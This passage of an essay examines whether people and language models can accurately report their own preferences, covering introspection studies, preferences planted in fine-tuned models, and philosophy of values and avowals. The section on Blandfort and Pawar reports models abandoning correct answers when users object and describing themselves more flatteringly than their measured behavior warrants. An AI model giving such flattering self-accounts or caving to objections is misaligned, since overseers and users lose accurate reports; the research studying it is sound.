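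To find out whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed other participants all of someone's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights. The table gives the average correlation with the fitted weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
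|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting on themselves | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers who saw the choices | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

These are high figures. Before seeing any results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. People also did better than the observers, so they seem to know something about their choices that the choices alone don't reveal. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably comes from introspection. They acknowledge that it could instead come from private memories or from people's theories about themselves, but people with more experience choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, which is some evidence against this.

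The model assumes a planner, so its fitted weights don't directly measure what anyone values. As in the travel studies, reversing the weights and the planner together leaves the fit unchanged. Here, this reversal would change the correlation from 0.80 to −0.80, which would imply that people are badly wrong about what they value.

Less extreme assumptions about the planner matter too. Morris and colleagues found only 40 percent of participants fitted the standard model, in which people weigh everything up. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed everyone chose that way, and Morris and colleagues think this is one reason those studies misjudged how well people know themselves. Their own models assume that a person uses the same weights and the same method throughout, and that attributes don't interact. They expect errors in the models to add noise, which would make people look less accurate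 than they are.

A weight can also accurately describe someone's choices but mislead us about her values. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Suppose Ruth considered only size because she had 100 choices to make. The model would give traffic a weight of zero, and she could accurately report that she had ignored it. A helper who concluded that she didn't care about traffic might rent her a large apartment beside a highway.

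Fitted weights are also noisy, so a correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean people are wrong about themselves. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, simulated parents who knew their own weights perfectly. Their stated weights still correlated only about 0.7 on average with the weights estimated from their choices. Real parents, though, consistently underestimated how much they relied on a source called *The Cash Report*, stating average weights of 6 to 12 percent when their choices implied 12 to 17 percent.

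Reports match choices less closely when researchers ask about broad values instead of kitchens and traffic. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had 47 people fill in a standard questionnaire on ten values, such as security and benevolence. They then read over 100 everyday dilemmas and picked one of four actions for each, with each action expressing a different value. The values people stated correlated at 0.41 with the values their picks expressed. Part of the gap must be noise, since people who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the study mostly compares one kind of questionnaire answer with another.

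People may also lack words for some of what drives their choices. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained programs to predict which texts people had rewarded, for instance by publishing a story or upvoting a joke. They then limited the programs to criteria that could be written down. The written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference in fields such as mathematics and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in creative writing, humor and peer review. The study examined the shared taste of groups, and algorithms wrote the criteria, but it still suggests how an honest and perceptive person might give an incomplete account of what she likes.

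### Preferences planted in language models

Experimenters can't give people a random set of new preferences and then ask about them, but they can do something close to this with a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of human writing to produce text. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, such as one for ceiling height and one for natural light, and used them to work out which option the character would choose. They then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training examples.

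After the training, the models made new choices as each character and, in separate conversations, reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues treated the weights fitted to the new choices as the true weights, since a model might not have learned exactly the ones they had tried to plant. The fitted weights were close to the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models answered the same questions without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

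In a second round of training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is harder to interpret, because the models had to rely on their own ideas about what each character would like, and a different model with similar ideas might have predicted the weights just as well.

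Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that comparison for behavior that nobody had planted, and the results were much less encouraging. They tested twelve models and model settings on nine sets of tasks, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then compared the models' predictions about themselves with the measured rate of the behavior in each kind of situation. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its own behavior at least as well, at 0.28, and the average of what *other* models said about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35.

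On some tasks the models behaved very differently from one another, so there were differences to report, but their descriptions of themselves didn't reflect them. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at this. Models gave clearly more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On tasks where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower.

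Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that language models' reports partly matched their choices. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high, and said which attribute had mattered most. A statistical model of earlier choices predicted new choices 80 percent of the time. In 61 percent of cases, the language model named the same attribute that the statistical model identified as the main driver.

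Some of the mismatches may come from the question. Suppose each step up in safety adds 1 to an option's score and each step up in effectiveness adds 0.6. A drug that is two steps more effective then beats one that is a step safer, by 1.2 to 1, and effectiveness counts as the driver. A model that answered "safety" would be wrong about this choice but right about which attribute it weighs more heavily. Freedman and Toni describe the inferred driver as a reconstruction, not as the truth about what happened inside the model.

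Huang and colleagues also gave their questionnaire and dilemmas to ten language models, whose stated values matched their choices slightly less well than people's did.

| | What counted as the truth | Match with reports | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues, planted preferences | Weights fitted to the model's choices | 0.54 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 0.75 |
| Plunkett and colleagues, unplanted preferences | Weights fitted to the model's choices | 0.46 and 0.40 | 0.71 and 0.70 |
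| Freedman and Toni | Attribute that contributed most, according to a model of earlier choices | 61 percent | No such training |
| Huang and colleagues | Values expressed in answers to dilemmas | 0.32 | No such training |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Measured rates of behavior | 0.04 from a description, 0.24 from the exact questions | Better for the trained behavior, with no broad transfer |

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

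These findings are compatible because the studies tested reports of different things. The weight a model gives ceiling height affects every condo decision it makes, so the model may have that weight available when it answers. How often a model gives in to objections is a rate across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model contains such a rate, which would explain why training on reports transfers so poorly. Similarly, Ruth may know that she wants coffee now, but to say how often she gives in to her friends, she would have to think back and estimate.

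### From models back to people

Planting preferences in a model allows something close to the test we imagined for Alice. Plunkett and colleagues changed the preferences that drove models' choices, and the models' reports changed too, although nobody had yet trained them to report anything. The new preference weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually like. This is better evidence than a correlation between what a person says and does when their preferences were already there.

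If a model trained to choose like Macbeth also describes Macbeth's tastes correctly, its reports still may not reflect the state that drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training might have changed the model's choices and its descriptions separately. Testing this would require altering the part of the model that drives the choices after training, then checking whether the reports changed to match.

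The researchers planted a set of choices, so the mirror image also remains possible. If Macbeth had hated high ceilings, had the reverse of all his other tastes, and always picked the condo he liked less, he would have produced exactly the same training examples. The researchers know that they generated the examples by picking the option with the higher score, but the models' training data did not include that rule.

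There are several reasons not to apply these results to people. The models learned to talk about preferences by reading what people wrote about theirs, and then acquired Macbeth's tastes from a few dozen perfectly consistent choices. Ruth acquired her tastes and the words for them together, over years, from people who praised some of her choices and teased her about others. Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models were about as accurate as the most accurate people in earlier research, but similar scores don't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way.

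The discouraging results from models don't apply to people. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a second model that read a record of the first model's behavior predicted that behavior better than the first model did from its own record. In Morris and colleagues' study, observers who saw a person's choices did worse than the person. So the people seemed to have a private source of information that the models lacked, at least for choices about homes and movies.

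Morris and colleagues propose a version of the planting test for people. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the attributes of an option, in ways that are hard to predict. If people could report how their own weights had shifted, they probably wouldn't be relying on common sense. That would be good evidence that reports and choices draw on a shared inner state, though it would not show whether the cues had changed what people valued or distracted them from it.

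Training people's reports would be harder than training the models' reports, because Plunkett and colleagues had made up the models' weights and could tell them the right answers. If they had reversed the sign of every answer, the models would presumably have learned to say they disliked the ceilings they kept choosing. Nobody has a list of right answers for Ruth, so a teacher would most likely get them by fitting weights to her choices with an assumed planner. If that planner treated her morning coffee as a considered choice, the teacher would correct her whenever she said she would rather drink less of it, and her reports would match her fitted weights a little better after each lesson.

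## Whether such assumptions discover values or define them

If the teacher corrects Ruth so often that she stops saying she would rather drink less coffee, the teacher may have corrected a false belief she had about herself. But the teacher may only have enforced a decision to call whatever fits her choices her "preference." The same doubt applies to the other assumptions about speech. An observer who assumes that Ruth's regrets are genuine might be using them to find out what she values, or deciding what the phrase "what she values" will mean.

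### Assumptions as definitions

Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions* that such assumptions define values. Because no observation can confirm that regret reveals what people wanted, he concludes that assuming it does is part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of getting closer to one that already existed. On this view, a normative assumption is neither correct nor incorrect. People can only judge whether it gives a good definition, and for regret his answer is "kinda."

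He adds that an observer can apply such an assumption before or after looking at the evidence. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the account on which Ruth likes coffee and its mirror image. Her behavior doesn't change the odds. If the assumption favors the first account by 9 to 1, the observer can build it into the prior or add it as a final update. The odds come out at 9 to 1 either way, and the assumption alone produces what looks like a conclusion about Ruth.

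There could be a fact about what a person values even if no observation could reveal it. Likewise, the theory that invisible angels push every particle could be true, even though no experiment could favor it. To conclude that no compatible pair is the true one, Armstrong needs the further premise that observers could in principle establish every fact about what people value.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the related objection that his account seemed to assume moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. The commenter thought this might be reasonable but said that Armstrong hadn't argued for it, and that a realist could explain the post equally well. The realist would accept the theorem and add that some normative assumptions are true, but that people have to find out which by moral reflection, not by watching Ruth.

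Whether Ruth likes coffee isn't obviously a moral question, though, and someone could reject moral facts but still believe there are facts about what she likes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) treats values as psychological facts and argues that their structure lets an observer infer values a person has never shown. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things people care about, such as their health.

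In his model, the value of an outcome *o* is its value for its own sake, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$. His formula simplifies to

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i\big[V(x_i)-V(\text{not-}x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid \text{not-}o)\big].$$

Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −10 to having the flu and 0 to not having it, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −10 × −0.15, or 1.5. An observer who sees her get the shot can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and predict what she would think of a new treatment.

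This makes values look more like something in Miriam's head than a stipulation. But her mirror image fits the formula equally well, because reversing the sign of every basic value also reverses the derived values.

De Font-Reaulx also begins with a definition, on which how much someone values an outcome is how she would judge it if she encountered it. This still leaves plenty to discover, since people could be wrong about how Miriam would judge a new treatment. An observer who defines Ruth's values by her regrets could likewise be wrong about which coffees she will regret. Definition and discovery are therefore compatible, because the assumption settles what counts as a value and the evidence bears on which values a person has.

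The choice of definition still has consequences. Ruth called some of her coffees mistakes. An observer who defined her preferences by her choices would still serve her those coffees, while one who defined them by her later verdicts would not. Armstrong's test is whether people accept what a definition yields, but the result may depend on whose acceptance counts. Ruth's acceptance would be another utterance to interpret, and relying on the observer's acceptance would make her values depend partly on the observer's opinions.

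AI researchers often make this choice without discussing it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. In 82 percent, preferences stood in for values, typically with a person or another program picking the better of two answers from a language model. If Armstrong is right, these researchers still defined values through their training methods. The 82 percent may overstate how common this is, because the sample came from papers that cited four influential works, including some of the best-known research on training models from human preferences. The review also found that 53 percent of the papers treated values as static, but its annotators agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time.

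### The comparison with induction

Shah agrees that an assumption is unavoidable but is less troubled by it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that a capable machine would be very good at predicting what people would say they ought to do. What people would say is a factual question, and anyone can check the predictions by asking them. Shah pointed out that designers could then assume that people ought to do whatever they say they ought to do. He stressed that this was still an assumption, though maybe a very reasonable one.

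In a later exchange with a critic, Shah compared the assumption needed to get from "is" to "ought" with the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Nobody can deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he was happy to build an assumption of that kind into a machine. He thought that needing the first assumption was no more reason for despair than needing the second.

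Neither assumption has a non-circular proof. Someone who defends induction because it has always worked is using induction, and someone who trusts people's statements about what they ought to do because people say they ought to be trusted is already relying on that trust. The opposite of induction can be defended in the same circular way. A gambler who expects every pattern to break will lose day after day, and can take each loss as a sign that he is about to win.

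But rivals to ordinary induction make different predictions, so people who rely on them tend to find out they are wrong, as the gambler does when he runs out of money. Compatible pairs all predict the same behavior. Suppose Ruth says she ought to drink one cup a day, a helper makes her one cup, and she sulks all afternoon. Her sulking shows that the helper got her values wrong only if it is a better guide to them than her statement was. Perhaps she would gladly put up with a few bad afternoons to keep to one cup. Induction has held up through countless chances to go visibly wrong, which is a good reason to be comfortable with it, but Shah's assumption about "ought" has no comparable record.

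However, the assumption can lead to contradictions. Shlegeris gave the example of choosing between designs for a city. People might favor different designs depending on how the question was phrased, so the assumption would support incompatible plans. They also might not be able to tell from a plan what the city would be like, so a machine that searched for the plan with the most enthusiastic response could produce a bad city. Designers could ask people which phrasing to trust, but Lucas Perry, the podcast's host, observed that such questions only move the assumption to an earlier step.

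### Whether there is a hidden preference to report

People may give inconsistent answers because they have no settled preference to report. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who got the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, so the difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 was too low or $7.12 too high.

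Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use this case against economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, these economists imagine a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. The economists explain the faults in detail but take the inner chooser's rationality for granted.

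To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner's choice is supposed to reveal what Joe really prefers. But SuperReasoner may know everything about how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, and still find that neither is better overall. He would then feel drawn to whichever was at the front, as Joe does, and could take it without any error in reasoning. If rationality somehow required him to have a fixed preference, he could make one up, but it would reveal nothing about Joe.

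If Joe is like this, honesty and perfect introspection wouldn't help him report which dessert he prefers. But the example assumes that reasoning fails to settle his preference. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must always succeed, which is weaker than showing that it fails here. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household misreads a complicated tariff and pays more for the same energy. Ruth's wish to drink less coffee could be as definite as a household's wish for lower bills.

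The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of purified preferences was one of their targets, questioned their main criticisms in a reply, *On the Econ within* (2016). According to Hausman, they claimed that such preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defense, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. This defense therefore doesn't need an inner rational agent. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug, because a student could be consistent at $3.12, at $7.12 or anywhere in between.

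Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice that they call regularization. An economic model might assume that every job seeker has one home, although some people have two and others have none. To use the model, an analyst has to assign these people homes somewhat arbitrarily, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where they really live. A doctor choosing a treatment could likewise make a patient's inconsistent answers consistent without claiming to have discovered what the patient really prefers. Armstrong has a similar view of normative assumptions, but he applies it to everyone's values, while Infante and colleagues apply it where preferences conflict.

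### Avowals as commitments

When Ruth has no settled preference, saying what she wants may help her form one. When she said in March that she was trying to cut down, she may have been making up her mind. Philosophers call a sincere statement of this kind an *avowal*. Richard Moran argued in 2001 that people normally work out what they believe or want by considering what is true or worth wanting, and that they form the belief or desire by reaching a conclusion.

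In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer (2007) retells Moran's example of someone who observes her own mind with perfect accuracy but cannot influence it. Her reports would all be true, yet she would know her wishes only as a telepath might know a stranger's. McGeer and Moran think she would lack something important, and they conclude that people's authority about their own minds comes mainly from their part in shaping them. In *Expressing First-Person Authority*, Parrott similarly argues that listeners defer to a speaker about her own wishes because of her agency, not because she has better evidence.

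Moran thinks that a person who has to manipulate herself into an attitude is to that extent alienated from it. McGeer finds this too strict. A trainee pilot may have concluded that she should trust her instruments but still feel a strong pull to trust her gut, so she relies on warning buzzers and an attentive co-pilot. McGeer sees nothing unhealthy in this, and thinks people often have to regulate themselves to live up to what they have said. McGeer's view seems more realistic about drinking coffee. Ruth, for example, might tell a friend that she is cutting down so that the friend will tease her about a third cup.

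If her statement was a commitment, accuracy may be the wrong test for it. Suppose she drank four cups a day before she said "I'm someone who drinks two cups" and two a day afterwards. The statement didn't match what she had been drinking, but it helped her cut down to two. If she slips back to four, she needn't have misreported anything, but she has something to put right. McGeer lists ways to do this, including apologizing, explaining, changing one's behavior and taking the statement back.

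This also suggests another reading of the experiments in which people adopted a rule, broke it, and then changed their lottery choices to fit it. They may have been keeping a commitment, in which case their first choices needn't have been mistakes. (Commitment can't explain the close match between people's choices of homes and their stated weights, because they gave the weights after choosing.)

A helper would still have to decide which commitments count. Ruth may promise her doctor that she'll give up coffee and then tell a friend that life is too short to go without it. She may have made the promise only because the doctor nagged her. An observer can't infer from her behavior even the plausible rule that the helper should count only the commitments she made freely and would stand by on reflection.

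The helper's questions could also influence what Ruth commits to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that asking about preferences helps to form them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. A helper that asked Ruth "you do enjoy your coffee, don't you?" might create the commitment it could most easily satisfy. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's preferences only in ways that those people would endorse on reflection and that don't manipulate them. These conditions are sensible, but they are also normative assumptions, and the helper would have to ask Ruth to find out what she endorses. Even her reflection might not settle the question, since McGeer warns that people can reason their way into self-deception.

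A listener also has to tell a commitment from a mere sound. A kettle that displays "boiling soon" and then boils hasn't kept a promise. Ruth's words seem different because she is embarrassed by a third cup, accepts the teasing as fair and offers excuses. These reactions are also part of her policy, though, so the odd readings of "I value honesty" extend to them too. To rule those readings out, a listener needs the kind of charity that Davidson and Lewis relied on.

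McGeer's account does give the listener another source of evidence, the customs of the people around Ruth. People learn what counts as wanting or intending something by being held to what they say, so whether Ruth has committed herself depends partly on those customs. A stranger could learn a lot about them by noting when people protest and when they apologize, but would still have to assume that the noises people make after someone pours a third cup are protests.
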